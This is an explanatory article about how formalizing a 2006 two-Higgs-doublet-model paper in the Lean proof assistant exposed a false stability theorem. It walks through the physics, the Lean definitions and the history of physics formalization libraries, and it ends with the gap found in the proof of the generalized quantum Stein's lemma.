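# The invalid theorem that Lean exposed in a widely cited Higgs physics paper

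## Higgs potentials, stability and proof assistants

In March 2026 Joseph Tooby-Smith, of the computer science department at the University of Bath, reported that the main theorem of a widely cited particle physics paper was false. The paper, *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model*, by Maniatis, von Manteuffel and two colleagues, dates from 2006 and gives a test for whether the energy in a certain kind of theory has a lower bound. Tooby-Smith found the error while translating the paper's results into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) gives an explicit theory that passes the test although its energy has no lower bound. To the best of his knowledge, nobody had found a non-trivial error in a physics paper this way before.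 Maniatis, von Manteuffel and their colleagues accepted the finding. Their journal published a *Correction* (2026) on 6 July, and the revised paper contains the missing condition and a footnote thanking Tooby-Smith.

### The Higgs field and its potential

In physics, a field is a quantity that has a value at every point in space and time. Temperature is a simple example because its value is a single number. In the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles and every force except gravity, the value of the Higgs field is a pair of complex numbers called a doublet. The two numbers are grouped together because the symmetry behind the weak and electromagnetic forces mixes them, much as rotating a map mixes its north and east coordinates. This is a gauge symmetry, which means that two field values that it transforms into each other describe the same physical situation.

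The potential V gives the energy density of each constant value of the field. The gauge symmetry must leave V unchanged, so for a single doublet V can depend only on the doublet's length. The Standard Model potential is V = a r + b r², where r is the square of that length and a and b are adjustable numbers. Physicists call the first term quadratic and the second quartic because they count powers of the field, not of r.

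If a = −2 and b = 1, the potential is 0 at r = 0, falls to its minimum of −1 at r = 1, and then rises without limit. A field with this potential settles at a non-zero value throughout space and gives mass to particles that interact with it, such as the W and Z bosons, which carry the weak force.

If b is negative, the quartic term dominates at large r and V falls without limit. The field could always release more energy by growing further, so there would be no state of lowest energy and no vacuum around which to define particles. Such a theory predicts nothing, which is why Kannike (2016), in *Vacuum Stability of a General Scalar Potential of a Few Fields*, requires any physical potential to have a lower bound. This argument treats the field classically. According to Maniatis and colleagues, the physicist Symanzik asked long ago whether quantum effects could rescue a potential without a lower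 bound, and later work showed that a consistent quantum theory does need stability at the classical level.

From here on, a potential V is "stable" if there is a number c such that V ≥ c for every value of the fields. The usual term is "bounded from below". Physicists also call a vacuum stable if the field does not move from its present state to one of lower energy, which Coyle, Ireland and Wagner treat as a separate requirement.

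### Why two doublets

Maniatis and Nachtmann (2015) point out in *Stability and symmetry breaking in the general n-Higgs-doublet model* that nothing in the theory limits the number of Higgs doublets to one. The particle discovered in 2012 behaves much like the single Higgs boson of the Standard Model, but a larger Higgs sector can also contain a particle that behaves this way.

There are several reasons to add a second doublet. Supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry that would cancel the large quantum corrections to the Higgs mass, requires at least two. A second doublet might also help explain why the universe contains more matter than antimatter. The usual explanation requires an abrupt change in the early universe, and with only one doublet the Higgs boson is too heavy for that change to have occurred. Doublets are also convenient to add because they leave the predicted relation between the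 W and Z masses intact to a first approximation. Experimenters have measured this relation very precisely, and many other kinds of Higgs field would spoil the prediction unless someone tuned the parameters by hand.

The two-Higgs-doublet model, or 2HDM, has a more complicated potential than the Standard Model. Two doublets contain eight real numbers. The gauge symmetry leaves four combinations of them unchanged: the squared lengths of the two doublets, and the real and imaginary parts of their inner product (a complex number that measures how closely the two doublets line up). A general potential needs four coefficients for its quadratic part and ten for its quartic part. With 14 parameters, compared with two in the Standard Model, it is no longer obvious which choices give a stable potential, so physicists need a test.

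### Necessary, sufficient, and the order of quantifiers

A condition is necessary for stability if every stable potential meets it. It is sufficient if every potential that meets it is stable. The one-doublet potential V = a r + b r² shows the difference:

- The condition b ≥ 0 is necessary but not sufficient. With b = 0 and a = −1 the potential is −r, which falls forever.
- The condition b > 0 is sufficient but not necessary, because b = 0 and a = 1 also gives a stable potential.
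- The condition "b is positive, or b is zero and a is not negative" is both.

A necessary and sufficient condition for stability determines whether any given potential is stable. The 2006 paper presented a condition as necessary and sufficient for potentials with two Higgs doublets, but Tooby-Smith proved that it is only necessary. To show that it is not sufficient, he needed only one unstable potential that satisfies it.

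How can a careful argument go wrong here? The trouble lies in the order of two phrases, "for every" and "there exists". Logicians call them quantifiers and write them ∀ and ∃. Take an endless list of parabolas, the n-th of which is f(x) = x² − 2nx. This equals (x − n)² − n², so the n-th parabola never drops below −n². The first bottoms out at −1, the tenth at −100, the thousandth at minus one million. For every parabola, then, there exists a lower bound. But there does not exist a lower bound for every parabola at once: whatever number someone proposes, a parabola further down the list dips beneath it. In symbols, the true statement is

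∀ n, ∃ c, ∀ x, c ≤ x² − 2nx

and the false one is

∃ c, ∀ n, ∀ x, c ≤ x² − 2nx.

In the true statement, c is chosen after n and may depend on it, whereas the false statement requires a single c to work for every n.

If the list were finite, the lowest of the individual bounds would hold for every case, so the problem arises only with infinitely many cases. Two Higgs doublets can grow in a continuum of directions, and along each one the potential again has the form a r + b r², with a and b depending on the direction. Finding a lower bound in each direction does not prove stability, which requires a single bound that holds in all of them. Tooby-Smith also concludes from his counterexample that checking a potential along rays does not always determine whether it is stable.

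### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, also called an interactive theorem prover. The user writes both a statement and its proof, and the program checks them. *The internals of Lean* (van Doorn, 2024) distinguishes proof assistants from computer algebra systems, which calculate quickly and are right most of the time, and from automated theorem provers, which take a statement and either find a proof or fail. Leo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, calls it the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Other proof assistants include Rocq, Isabelle and Agda.

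Every expression in Lean has a type, which one can think of as the set it belongs to. The notation `3 : ℕ` means that 3 is a term of the type of natural numbers. Lean works by treating statements as types too. The terms of a statement are its proofs, so a true statement is a type with at least one term and a false statement is an empty type. Proving a statement `p` means writing down a term `t` such that `t : p`.

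The rules of logic fit this scheme well, though Lean's official textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, allows readers to regard it as a trick. A proof of "p and q" is a pair containing a proof of p and a proof of q. A proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. To prove that "p and q" implies "q and p", one writes a function that takes a pair and returns it in the opposite order. A proof of "p if and only if q" consists of two implications, so proving in Lean that a condition is necessary and sufficient requires proving that it is sufficient. Checking a proof then means checking that a term has the right type, which is the kind of mechanical task that compilers have done for decades.

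Lean's kernel does this check. Full proof terms get very long, so few people write them out. Instead they write tactics, short commands such as "simplify" or "split into cases", which Lean runs to build the term. A tactic can be complicated and have bugs without putting the result at risk because, as *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains, the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. Users therefore have to trust only the kernel, though it is also a program and has had a bug of its own. If the kernel rejects a proof, the statement may still be true. The user may have missed a step, and it takes a person or another proof to find out whether the statement is false.

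Someone writing a proof in Lean can cite a standard inequality from Mathlib, the community library of formalized mathematics, instead of proving it from bare logic. Mathlib holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions by Hales's count, in 2.5 million lines from more than 700 contributors. Physlib is a younger library that does the same for physics, and Tooby-Smith began working on the 2006 paper for Physlib.

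Lean accepts the placeholder `sorry` as a proof of any statement, so that people can sketch a long argument and fill in the steps later. It prints a warning wherever `sorry` appears. A theorem can also inherit a gap from an earlier result that it uses, and Lean's editor still marks such a theorem as finished. Lean's reference manual therefore recommends the command `#print axioms`, which lists every unproved assumption behind a theorem. For an ordinary finished proof, the list contains at most three standard axioms. If it contains `sorryAx`, the proof of the theorem or of a result it depends on is incomplete.

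### Reading a definition

Here is how Tooby-Smith's paper defines stability in Lean:

```
def PotentialIsStable (P : PotentialParameters) : Prop :=
  ∃ c : ℝ, ∀ H : TwoHiggsDoublet, c ≤ potential P H
```

| Piece | How to read it |
|---|---|
| `def PotentialIsStable` | Define something with this name. |
| `(P : PotentialParameters)` | It takes an input P, a full set of parameters for the potential: six real and four complex numbers, which make up the 14 real ones. |
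| `: Prop` | The result is a proposition, that is, a statement. |
| `:=` | The definition itself follows. |
| `∃ c : ℝ,` | There exists a real number c such that |
| `∀ H : TwoHiggsDoublet,` | for every pair of Higgs doublets H |
| `c ≤ potential P H` | c is at most the value at H of the potential with parameters P. Lean writes a function's inputs after its name, without brackets. |

This is the definition of "stable" given earlier. Because `∃ c` comes first, c cannot depend on H. If the quantifiers were swapped, the line would mean only that for every H there is some number at or below the potential at H. That is true of any potential, since its value at H is such a number, so every 2HDM would count as stable.

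For each choice of P, the definition makes `PotentialIsStable P` a statement that may be true or false, and proving or refuting it is separate work. Lean's kernel checks proofs against the definition as written, but it cannot check whether the definition matches what physicists mean by stability, so a person has to compare the formal statement with the original.

### By hand or by machine

Until recently, people did all this writing themselves. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres in three dimensions, took about 20 work-years, according to Hales. In autoformalization, an AI system reads a paper and writes the formal version. Hales says this became a practical tool in 2026. In September 2025, the company Math Inc. still had to guide its system whenever it got stuck on the prime number theorem. By March 2026, the company had a formal proof of the optimal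 sphere packing in 24 dimensions, and one of its researchers told Scientific American that the system was given only the paper. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 11 days.

Tooby-Smith found the Higgs error without extensive use of AI. He counts this as an extra guarantee that the formal statements match the intended physics, because a person wrote and checked each of them. "Guarantee" may be a little strong, since people misread definitions too. But the definition of stability is two lines long, and any physicist who has learned the symbols in the table can check it.

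## 2006: the stability theorem and its argument

By 2006 no experiment had found a Higgs boson, but theorists had been studying models with two Higgs doublets for decades. Most theorists simplified the potential by imposing symmetries, which removed many of its 14 parameters. Maniatis and three colleagues, all at Heidelberg University, wanted a test that would work for the general potential. The *European Physical Journal C* received their paper on 6 July 2006, exactly twenty years before it published the *Correction*, and put it online on 24 October 2006.

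### From eight numbers to four

Their first step was to take the gauge symmetry out of the problem by working only with quantities that it leaves unchanged. Write Φ1 and Φ2 for the two doublets, |Φ1| and |Φ2| for their lengths, and Φ1†Φ2 for their inner product. The paper uses four real numbers, which Tooby-Smith calls the Gram vector:

- K0 = |Φ1|² + |Φ2|²
- K1 = 2 Re(Φ1†Φ2)
- K2 = 2 Im(Φ1†Φ2)
- K3 = |Φ1|² − |Φ2|²

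K0 measures the total size of the fields and K3 how that size divides between them.

Some sets of four numbers cannot occur. K0 is a sum of squares, so K0 ≥ 0. There is also an upper limit on the other three. From the definitions, K0² − K3² = 4|Φ1|²|Φ2|² and K1² + K2² = 4|Φ1†Φ2|². The size of an inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, so

K1² + K2² + K3² ≤ K0².

Maniatis and colleagues proved in an appendix that every Gram vector that meets these two conditions comes from some pair of doublets. If any did not, a test based on Gram vectors might reject a potential because of values that the fields can never reach. They also proved that any two pairs of doublets with the same Gram vector differ only by a gauge transformation.

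To see why, suppose Φ1 is not zero. A gauge transformation can bring it to the form (a, 0) with a = √((K0 + K3)/2). The first component of Φ2 must then be (K1 + iK2)/(2a). The length of Φ2 fixes the size of its second component, and the inequality above guarantees that the square of this size is not negative. Only the phase of that component is still free, and another gauge transformation removes it. If Φ1 is zero, the same construction works with the doublets exchanged.

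The potential therefore depends on the fields only through these four numbers. Their possible values form a region with the same shape as the forward light cone in special relativity, with K0 in the place of time. The forward light cone is the set of events that a signal sent from here and now can reach.

### The potential along a direction

The squared lengths and the inner product are all linear in the Gram vector. Terms with two powers of the fields are therefore linear in K, and terms with four powers are quadratic in K. The general potential becomes

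V = ξ0K0 + Σ ξaKa + η00K0² + 2K0 Σ ηaKa + Σ ηabKaKb,

where a and b run from 1 to 3 and ηab = ηba. There are four coefficients ξ, one η00, three ηa and six independent ηab, which makes 14.

The next step separates the size of the fields from their direction. For K0 > 0, let k = (K1, K2, K3)/K0. By the inequality above, k lies in a ball of radius 1. Multiplying both doublets by s multiplies K0 by s² and leaves k unchanged, so each point of the ball represents a direction in which the fields can grow. At k = (0, 0, 1) only Φ1 is non-zero, and at (0, 0, −1) only Φ2 is. At (1, 0, 0) the two doublets are equal. At the centre of the ball they have equal lengths and are perpendicular.

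In terms of K0 and k the potential is

V = K0 J2(k) + K0² J4(k),

with

J2(k) = ξ0 + Σ ξaka,

J4(k) = η00 + 2 Σ ηaka + Σ ηabkakb.

Along any one direction, V has the same form as the one-doublet potential, a r + b r², with r = K0, a = J2 and b = J4. The case K0 = 0 needs no separate treatment because both doublets, and therefore V, are zero.

In the notation most physicists use, the quartic part of the potential has seven coefficients, λ1 to λ7, and begins with ½λ1|Φ1|⁴ + ½λ2|Φ2|⁴. As a first example, setting λ1 = λ2 = 2 and every other parameter to zero gives the stable potential V = |Φ1|⁴ + |Φ2|⁴. Since |Φ1|² = (K0 + K3)/2 and |Φ2|² = (K0 − K3)/2, this equals (K0² + K3²)/2. Hence J2 = 0 and J4 = (1 + k3²)/2, which lies between ½ and 1 in every direction.

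### Three grades of stability and condition C

Maniatis and colleagues distinguished three grades of stability:

| Grade | Requirement in every direction k | What V does as K0 grows |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | J4 > 0 | Rises without limit because of the quartic part alone |
| Weak | J4 > 0, or J4 = 0 and J2 > 0 | Rises without limit, in some directions perhaps only because of the quadratic part |
| At least marginal | J4 > 0, or J4 = 0 and J2 ≥ 0 | Rises without limit or stays at zero |

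Every strongly stable potential also meets the weak requirement, and every weakly stable one meets the marginal requirement, in the bottom row, which Tooby-Smith later named condition C. Potentials that meet condition C but not the weak requirement make up the marginal case. Each has at least one direction in which J4 and J2 are both zero, so V is exactly zero along that direction however large the fields become.

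Stability depends on how V behaves as K0 goes to infinity, and therefore on the signs of J4 and J2. The 2006 proof consists of one sentence, in which the authors wrote that condition C is equivalent to V ≥ 0 for K0 → ∞ "in all possible directions" and is therefore necessary and sufficient.

One half of the theorem, that a stable potential must meet condition C, is correct as stated. If J4 is negative in some direction, or J4 is zero and J2 is negative, V decreases without bound along that direction.

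The other half needs more care because Condition C gives a lower bound in each direction, whereas stability requires a single bound for all of them. For strongly stable potentials, the missing step is easy to supply. J4 is continuous and the ball includes its surface, so J4 has a smallest value m, which is positive. J2 is at least some number −M, with M > 0. Then V ≥ mK0² − MK0 in all directions, and this is never less than −M²/(4m).

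For weakly stable potentials, J2 is positive wherever J4 is zero. Because J2 is continuous, it is also positive in all nearby directions, so V ≥ 0 there. In the remaining directions, J4 again has a positive minimum, so the bound from the strong case applies.

Neither argument covers the marginal case. J2 can be negative in directions arbitrarily close to one where J2 and J4 both vanish, and J4 has no positive lower bound over those directions. Some marginal potentials are still stable, but the sentence in the paper gives no reason why all of them should be, and Tooby-Smith found one that is not.

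"Marginally stable" is hard to read as only a label for condition C, a reading that would make the sentence true by definition. The same passage starts from the requirement that V be bounded from below, and the paper concludes that its theorem gives "a complete characterisation of the stability properties" of the general potential.

### The recipe of Theorem 1

Condition C concerns infinitely many directions, so nobody can check it one direction at a time. Theorem 1 reduces the check to at most ten numbers by considering only the stationary points of J4. These are the points inside the ball where J4 has no slope and the points on the surface where it has no slope along the surface. J4 must take its lowest value at one of these points.

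The algebra is easier after a rotation. If one replaces Φ1 and Φ2 by suitable mixtures of the two, the vector (K1, K2, K3) rotates. One can choose the rotation so that the 3 × 3 matrix of the ηab, which the authors call E, has non-zero entries only on its diagonal. These entries μ1, μ2 and μ3 are its eigenvalues. Only 11 parameters then remain, and

J4(k) = η00 + Σ (2ηaka + μaka²).

At a stationary point inside the ball, μaka = −ηa for each a. On the surface the slope of J4 must point straight outwards or inwards, which means that it is a multiple of k. This gives

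(μa − u) ka = −ηa,

where the unknown number u is a Lagrange multiplier, fixed by the requirement |k| = 1. With u = 0 the equation is the one for the inside of the ball, so a single formula covers both kinds of point: ka(u) = −ηa/(μa − u).

Now define f(u) = J4(k(u)) + u(1 − |k(u)|²). The added term is zero at every stationary point, because either u = 0 or |k| = 1. So f gives the value of J4 there. Inserting the formula for k(u) produces

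f(u) = u + η00 − Σ ηa²/(μa − u),

and the derivative of this function is

f′(u) = 1 − Σ ηa²/(μa − u)² = 1 − |k(u)|².

The derivative shows where k(u) lies: on the surface if f′(u) = 0, inside the ball if f′(u) > 0.

The formula for k(u) divides by zero when u equals one of the eigenvalues μa. If the corresponding ηa is not zero, the equation has no solution for that u. If ηa is zero, the equation holds for any ka, and that u can have a family of stationary points, all with the same value of J4.

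The values of u that matter form the set I:

| Candidate | It belongs to I if | Number at most |
|---|---|---|
| A solution of f′(u) = 0 | always | 6 |
| u = 0 | f′(0) > 0 | 1 |
| An eigenvalue μa | f is finite there and f′(μa) ≥ 0 | 3 |

The top row has at most six values because clearing the denominators in f′(u) = 0 leaves a polynomial equation of degree six.

Theorem 1 then classifies any potential with a quartic part as follows:

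- If f is positive at every value in I, the potential is strongly stable.
- If f is negative at some value in I, the potential is unstable.
- If f is never negative on I but is zero somewhere, the quadratic part decides.

In this last situation one needs J2 in the directions where J4 vanishes. The function

g(u) = ξ0 − Σ ξaηa/(μa − u)

is J2 at the point k(u), so if u is not an eigenvalue, the number to check is g(u). If u is an eigenvalue, there can be a family of such directions, and the lowest value of J2 among them is g(u) − |ξ⊥|√f′(u). Here ξ⊥ is the part of (ξ1, ξ2, ξ3) that lies along the axes on which k is free, and g leaves out the terms in which ηa and μa − u are both zero.

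If all these numbers are positive, the potential is weakly stable. If any is negative, it is unstable. If none is negative but at least one is zero, the theorem assigns "marginal stability". The theorem fails in this last case, because Tooby-Smith's potential meets the condition but is unstable.

Theorem 1 also covers potentials with no quartic part. In that case V = K0 J2(k), and the smallest value of J2 on the ball is ξ0 − |ξ|, where |ξ| is the length of (ξ1, ξ2, ξ3). The potential is stable if this value is positive and unstable if it is negative. If it is zero, Theorem 1 classifies the potential as marginally stable, which is correct here because V is never negative.

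### Running the recipe

For the safe potential V = |Φ1|⁴ + |Φ2|⁴, the coefficients are η00 = ½ and η1 = η2 = η3 = 0, and the eigenvalues are 0, 0 and ½. Every term of the sums vanishes, so f(u) = u + ½ and f′(u) = 1, which has no zeros. The set I contains 0 because f′(0) is positive, and the eigenvalues add ½, so I = {0, ½}. At these values f is ½ and 1, which are both positive, so the potential is strongly stable.

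J4 equals ½ on the disc k3 = 0, where the doublets have equal lengths, and 1 at the poles k3 = ±1, where only one doublet is non-zero.

Changing λ2 produces the other outcomes:

| Quartic part | λ1, λ2 | f(u) | I | f on I | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| \|Φ1\|⁴ + \|Φ2\|⁴ | 2, 2 | u + ½ | 0, ½ | ½, 1 | strongly stable |
| \|Φ1\|⁴ − \|Φ2\|⁴ | 2, −2 | u + 1/(4u) | −½, ½ | −1, 1 | unstable |
| \|Φ1\|⁴ | 2, 0 | u + ¼ − 1/(4 − 16u) | 0, ½ | 0, 1 | the quadratic part decides |

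In the bottom row, J4 vanishes when only the second doublet grows. With an added quadratic term m|Φ2|², where m is an adjustable number, the recipe gives g(0) = m, and the correction term is zero because f′(0) = 0. So the potential is weakly stable for positive m and unstable for negative m. For m = 0, the equality clause gives marginal stability. This is correct in this case, because the potential is then |Φ1|⁴, which is never negative.

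### The examples in the paper

Maniatis and colleagues tried their method on two known models. One was the Minimal Supersymmetric Standard Model, the simplest supersymmetric extension of the Standard Model. Its quartic part has the form

J4 = p(1 − k1² − k2²) + qk3²,

where p and q are positive numbers that depend on the strengths of the electroweak forces. Here f(u) = u + p and I = {−p, 0, q}, and the values of f are 0, p and p + q. The zero comes from the circle k1² + k2² = 1, k3 = 0, along which the quartic part vanishes. Physicists call these directions D-flat.

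Strong stability is therefore impossible in this model, so stability depends on the quadratic part of the potential. The lowest value of J2 on the circle is ξ0 − √(ξ1² + ξ2²), and the model is weakly stable if this is positive. In terms of the model's masses, this is the condition physicists already knew, and the authors presented the agreement as a check on their method.

If the number is exactly zero, Theorem 1 gives marginal stability, which is again correct for this model. To see this, we can rotate the axes so that ξ1 = −ξ0 and ξ2 = 0. Because k1 is at most 1, J2 is at least −|ξ3k3|. Because k lies in the ball, J4 is at least (p + q)k3². Together these give V ≥ (p + q)K3² − |ξ3K3|, which never falls below −ξ3²/(4(p + q)). Testing the equality clause on the best-known model with two doublets would therefore have shown nothing wrong.

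The other example was a potential with nine parameters from *The Higgs Hunter's Guide*, a 1990 textbook by Gunion, Haber, Kane and Dawson. The 2006 paper derived only the conditions for strong stability, which are four inequalities. With an additional symmetry, these reproduce a result that Deshpande and Ma published in 1978. Neither example relied on the equality clause.

Besides analysing stability, the authors located all the stationary points of V and asked which of them could be the vacuum of the real world. The vacuum must leave the gauge symmetry of electromagnetism intact, which requires K0² = K1² + K2² + K3² with K0 > 0, so that the two doublets are parallel. Their criterion selects the point whose Lagrange multiplier is positive and the largest of all. That multiplier also gives the mass of the charged Higgs particle. For this work they assumed a stable potential, and they used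 the weak stability condition where they needed a precise one.

### How physicists used the paper

According to Tooby-Smith, the paper became a standard reference for the stability of the 2HDM potential. *Publication data of Maniatis, Markos*, a page from IPMU, a physics and mathematics institute at the University of Tokyo, lists it among Maniatis's most cited papers. But citations do not show how many people relied on the full theorem. Tooby-Smith notes that many authors consider only the quartic part of the potential when they discuss stability, in which case the equality clause does not arise.

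The change of variables has been at least as useful as the theorem. Physicists call it the bilinear formalism, because each component of the Gram vector combines two field values, and a second group developed it independently. *The general Two-Higgs Doublet Model in a gauge-invariant form* (Sartore, Maniatis and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that the potential depends only on such gauge-independent quantities. It lists stability, electroweak symmetry breaking and CP symmetry, which relates particles to antimatter in a mirror image, among the properties that can be studied this way, and none of this depends on condition C.

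In 2015, Maniatis and Nachtmann extended the method to any number n of doublets. The general potential then has n²(n² + 3)/2 parameters, which is 14 for two doublets and 54 for three. For more than two doublets, the allowed region is more complicated than a ball, but V can still be written as K0 J2(k) + K0² J4(k). Maniatis and Nachtmann again stated condition C as necessary and sufficient, and justified it with the same sentence about V in each direction.

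## 2024 to 2025: putting physics into Lean

Theorem 1 had stood for almost eighteen years when Tooby-Smith (2024), then at Cornell University, presented HepLean, a library of particle physics in Lean. People had put physics into proof assistants before. Eric Lu wrote parts of special relativity in Coq (today's Rocq) in 2017, and others had covered optical systems in HOL Light and Lagrangian mechanics in Isabelle. In Lean, Tyler Josephson's group had formalized two theories of how gas molecules stick to surfaces, in *Formalizing chemical physics using the Lean theorem prover*. These were stand-alone projects, but Tooby-Smith wanted HepLean to grow the way Mathlib had, with later results building on earlier ones.

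Tooby-Smith gave four reasons for the project. A library makes results easier to find because it keeps everything on one subject in one place instead of in dozens of papers. It helps people prove new theorems, partly because AI systems can train on it. It offers new ways to teach, such as games in which the player completes a proof and Lean checks it. It also makes papers easier to review, because Lean rejects a missing minus sign or factor of 2 that a typesetting program would accept. He even wrote that putting results into HepLean removes the need for a human to review their mathematics.

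The hope about AI came true fairly soon, when *PhysProver* (2026) trained a model on the library's theorems by reinforcement learning, rewarding proofs that passed Lean's check.

### Quarks, anomalies and the Higgs

One of HepLean's first three subjects was the Cabibbo–Kobayashi–Maskawa (CKM) matrix, a 3 × 3 table of complex numbers that describes how the weak force turns one kind of quark into another. The squared magnitudes of the entries in each row add up to 1. Changing the phases of the quark fields alters the matrix but not the physics, so HepLean treats two matrices as equivalent if they differ only in this way. Its main theorem about CKM matrices is that each is equivalent to one in a standard form with four real parameters.

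Another subject was anomaly cancellation. If a theory contains an extra force, each matter particle has a charge under that force, and the quantum theory is consistent only if the charges solve certain polynomial equations. For one family of particles, one of these equations is 3Q + L = 0, where Q and L are the charges of the left-handed quarks and leptons. The Standard Model's values, 1/6 and −1/2, satisfy it.

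Here HepLean went beyond textbooks and included the main results of several research papers. In one of them, from 2020, Lohitsiri and Tong showed that rational charges that solve all the other equations also solve the one that involves gravity. Their proof depends on the fact that no two non-zero whole cubes add up to a third, which is Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes. Mathlib did not yet contain this result, so Tooby-Smith made it an explicit assumption of Lohitsiri and Tong's theorem.

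HepLean's Higgs material covered only the single doublet of the Standard Model. It included proofs of where the potential takes its minimum and of the potential's smoothness as a function of space and time. The potential of the two-Higgs-doublet model was first on the list of next goals, and Tooby-Smith expected it to be "fairly straightforward".

### Starting points instead of axioms

Some formalization projects begin with axioms. In 2021, for example, Schmoetten, Palmer and Fleuriot formalized a set of axioms for the spacetime of special relativity in Isabelle. But much of physics has no agreed axioms from which such a library could begin, and in *Physics and proof theory* (2012), Woltzenlogel Paleo agreed with critics of axiomatization about many of its drawbacks.

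Tooby-Smith instead starts where a physicist would start in a paper and proves what follows. Someone can later derive the starting point from something deeper. For example, HepLean defines the Higgs potential by its formula, and the theorems about the minimum would still hold if a later version derived that formula from the gauge symmetry. Where several sets of axioms compete, as in special relativity, the library can connect each of them to the textbook theory without depending on any. Physlib has since made this independence a written requirement.

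In *A Perspective on Interactive Theorem Provers in Physics*, Tooby-Smith (2025) argues that physics can enter a Lean library if its mathematics is well defined, even if it is not rigorously justified. A physicist who sets a small term to zero may have no proof that this is harmless, but can state it in Lean as a hypothesis. Path integrals in quantum field theory lack a rigorous foundation, but the steps from the starting formula to a prediction for particle collisions are definite enough to write down. Loose approximation is harder to formalize. Physicists may round both 800 and 1,200 to 1,000 but refuse to replace 1,200 with 800, and it is difficult to turn that habit into a consistent rule.

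People can choose their own starting point in Lean, but Lean cannot check whether it makes physical sense, just as it cannot check whether the definition of stability does. People can also add assumptions that contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from those. Tooby-Smith therefore tells readers to check the definitions and assumptions before they draw conclusions about a result. This advice is much more cautious than his 2024 remark about review.

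### The case for one shared library

By the time this article appeared in the journal *Advanced Science* in October 2025, Tooby-Smith had moved to Bath and HepLean had become PhysLean. The new name reflected a wider scope, which now included electromagnetism, quantum mechanics, statistical mechanics, condensed matter and string theory. The additions included Maxwell's equations, the quantum harmonic oscillator and Wick's theorem, a standard tool for calculations in quantum field theory. *Formalization of physics index notation in Lean 4* (2024) describes how Tooby-Smith implemented the index notation that physicists use for vectors and tensors in Lean.

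The article lists the benefits of Lean for an individual physicist. Lean checks a result and reveals which assumptions it needs. Physicists can search the library by mathematical structure instead of by keyword, and can use an AI system's proof without worrying about its logic. They can also write a simulation in Lean with the same definitions that appear in the theorems.

Most of the article, though, is about organization. Tooby-Smith argues for a single open library that the community runs. Undergraduates, for example, learn electromagnetism with electric and magnetic fields, while particle physicists derive it from a gauge symmetry. A shared library can contain a theorem that links the two approaches, a connection that separate formalizations would leave unproved. Under this proposal, anyone who finds an existing definition inadequate should improve it for everyone instead of writing a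 rival version. Automated checks and an expert reviewer would then decide whether the change goes in.

Tooby-Smith thinks all this does not belong in Mathlib, because Mathlib's theorems are meant to be very general and it has no place for the physical meaning of a result. For example, the state of a quantum bit and the value of a Higgs doublet are both pairs of complex numbers, but a physicist would never want to substitute one for the other. A physics library can give them different types, and Lean will then reject the substitution.

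He concedes that physicists aren't used to working this way. They mostly work alone or in small teams, often in secret until they publish, and it is unclear who deserves credit when one person improves another's formalization halfway through a paper. He also wants a human to approve anything an AI system contributes, in case it got a definition wrong.

These are sensible arguments for a library, but there was still no good example of one catching a mistake. The closest was a result in quantum information, but people had already found the flaw in its published proof without a computer.

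### The generalized quantum Stein's lemma

Suppose a seller claims that a coin has heads on both sides, and the only other possibility is that it is a fair coin. A buyer tosses it n times and accepts the claim if every toss comes up heads. A fair coin passes this test with probability 1/2ⁿ, so each extra toss halves the risk of being fooled.

Stein's lemma gives the general rate at which this risk falls. In the quantum version, the buyer receives n copies of a quantum state and must decide by measurement whether the state is ρ, as the seller claims, or σ. If the buyer tolerates some fixed probability of rejecting a true claim, the smallest possible probability of accepting a false one shrinks roughly as e^(−nD). Here D is the relative entropy D(ρ‖σ), which measures how easy it is to tell the two states apart. For the two coins, D = ln 2.

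The generalized lemma gives the cheat more freedom. Under the alternative, the n systems may be in any state from a set Sₙ, including states that correlate the systems with one another. Sₙ might contain, for example, all states of n pairs of particles without entanglement between two laboratories, entanglement being a correlation that the laboratories cannot create by acting locally and talking on the phone. The buyer then has to decide whether a source really supplies the entangled state ρ or whether someone without any entanglement is imitating it. According to the lemma, the risk still falls exponentially, at the rate

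R(ρ) = lim (1/n) min D(ρ⊗ⁿ‖σ) as n → ∞,

where ρ⊗ⁿ stands for n independent copies of ρ and the minimum runs over all σ in Sₙ.

Physicists cared about this because R could do for entanglement what entropy does in thermodynamics. If the lemma holds, R alone determines the rate at which any entangled state can be converted into another under a suitably broad class of operations, with each copy of ρ yielding R(ρ)/R(ω) copies of ω. The same would be true of other quantum resources.

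Fernando Brandão and Martin Plenio published a proof of the generalised quantum Stein's lemma in 2010. More than a decade later, someone found a mistake in a preprint that used their methods, and this led back to a lemma in the original proof. *On a gap in the proof of the generalised quantum Stein's lemma* (Berta et al., 2022), which Brandão and Plenio both co-wrote, explained what had gone wrong.

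The faulty step is an inequality that Brandão and Plenio needed, in which a certain variance, divided by n, is at most 1 for large n. They looked for the probabilities that maximize this variance, but seem to have left out the Lagrange multiplier that forces the probabilities to add up to 1. Berta and colleagues refuted the step with independent random draws. Let V be the variance of the logarithm of an outcome's probability in one draw. Variances of independent draws add up, so the total divided by the number of draws is always V, which can exceed 1. For example, V is about 1.01 if one outcome has probability 7/8 and three others have 1/24 each.

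This invalidated the proof, but the lemma might still have been true. (Condition C is a worse case because the stated result itself is false.) The half of the 2010 argument showing that the risk cannot fall faster than the rate R still held. Without the other half, the exchange rates for entanglement and for quantum resources in general were now proved only in special cases, by other methods.

One attempted repair failed because its estimates were not tight enough. Two complete proofs appeared in August 2024. *Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma and Second Law of Quantum Resource Theories* (Hayashi and Yamasaki, 2024) proves the lemma with fewer assumptions than Brandão and Plenio used. Ludovico Lami, another co-author of the paper on the gap, found a different proof.

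### What Lean found in the new proof

Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati (2025) put Hayashi and Yamasaki's proof into Lean in *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean*. They preferred this proof to Lami's because his uses infinite-dimensional spaces, which Mathlib supports less well. Soldati writes in *Quantum Information in L∃∀N!* that the lemma's recent history attracted them, and that the lemma was big enough that they would have to build a solid library to prove it. By October 2025 this library, Lean-QuantumInfo, had over 1,000 theorems and 15,000 lines of code.

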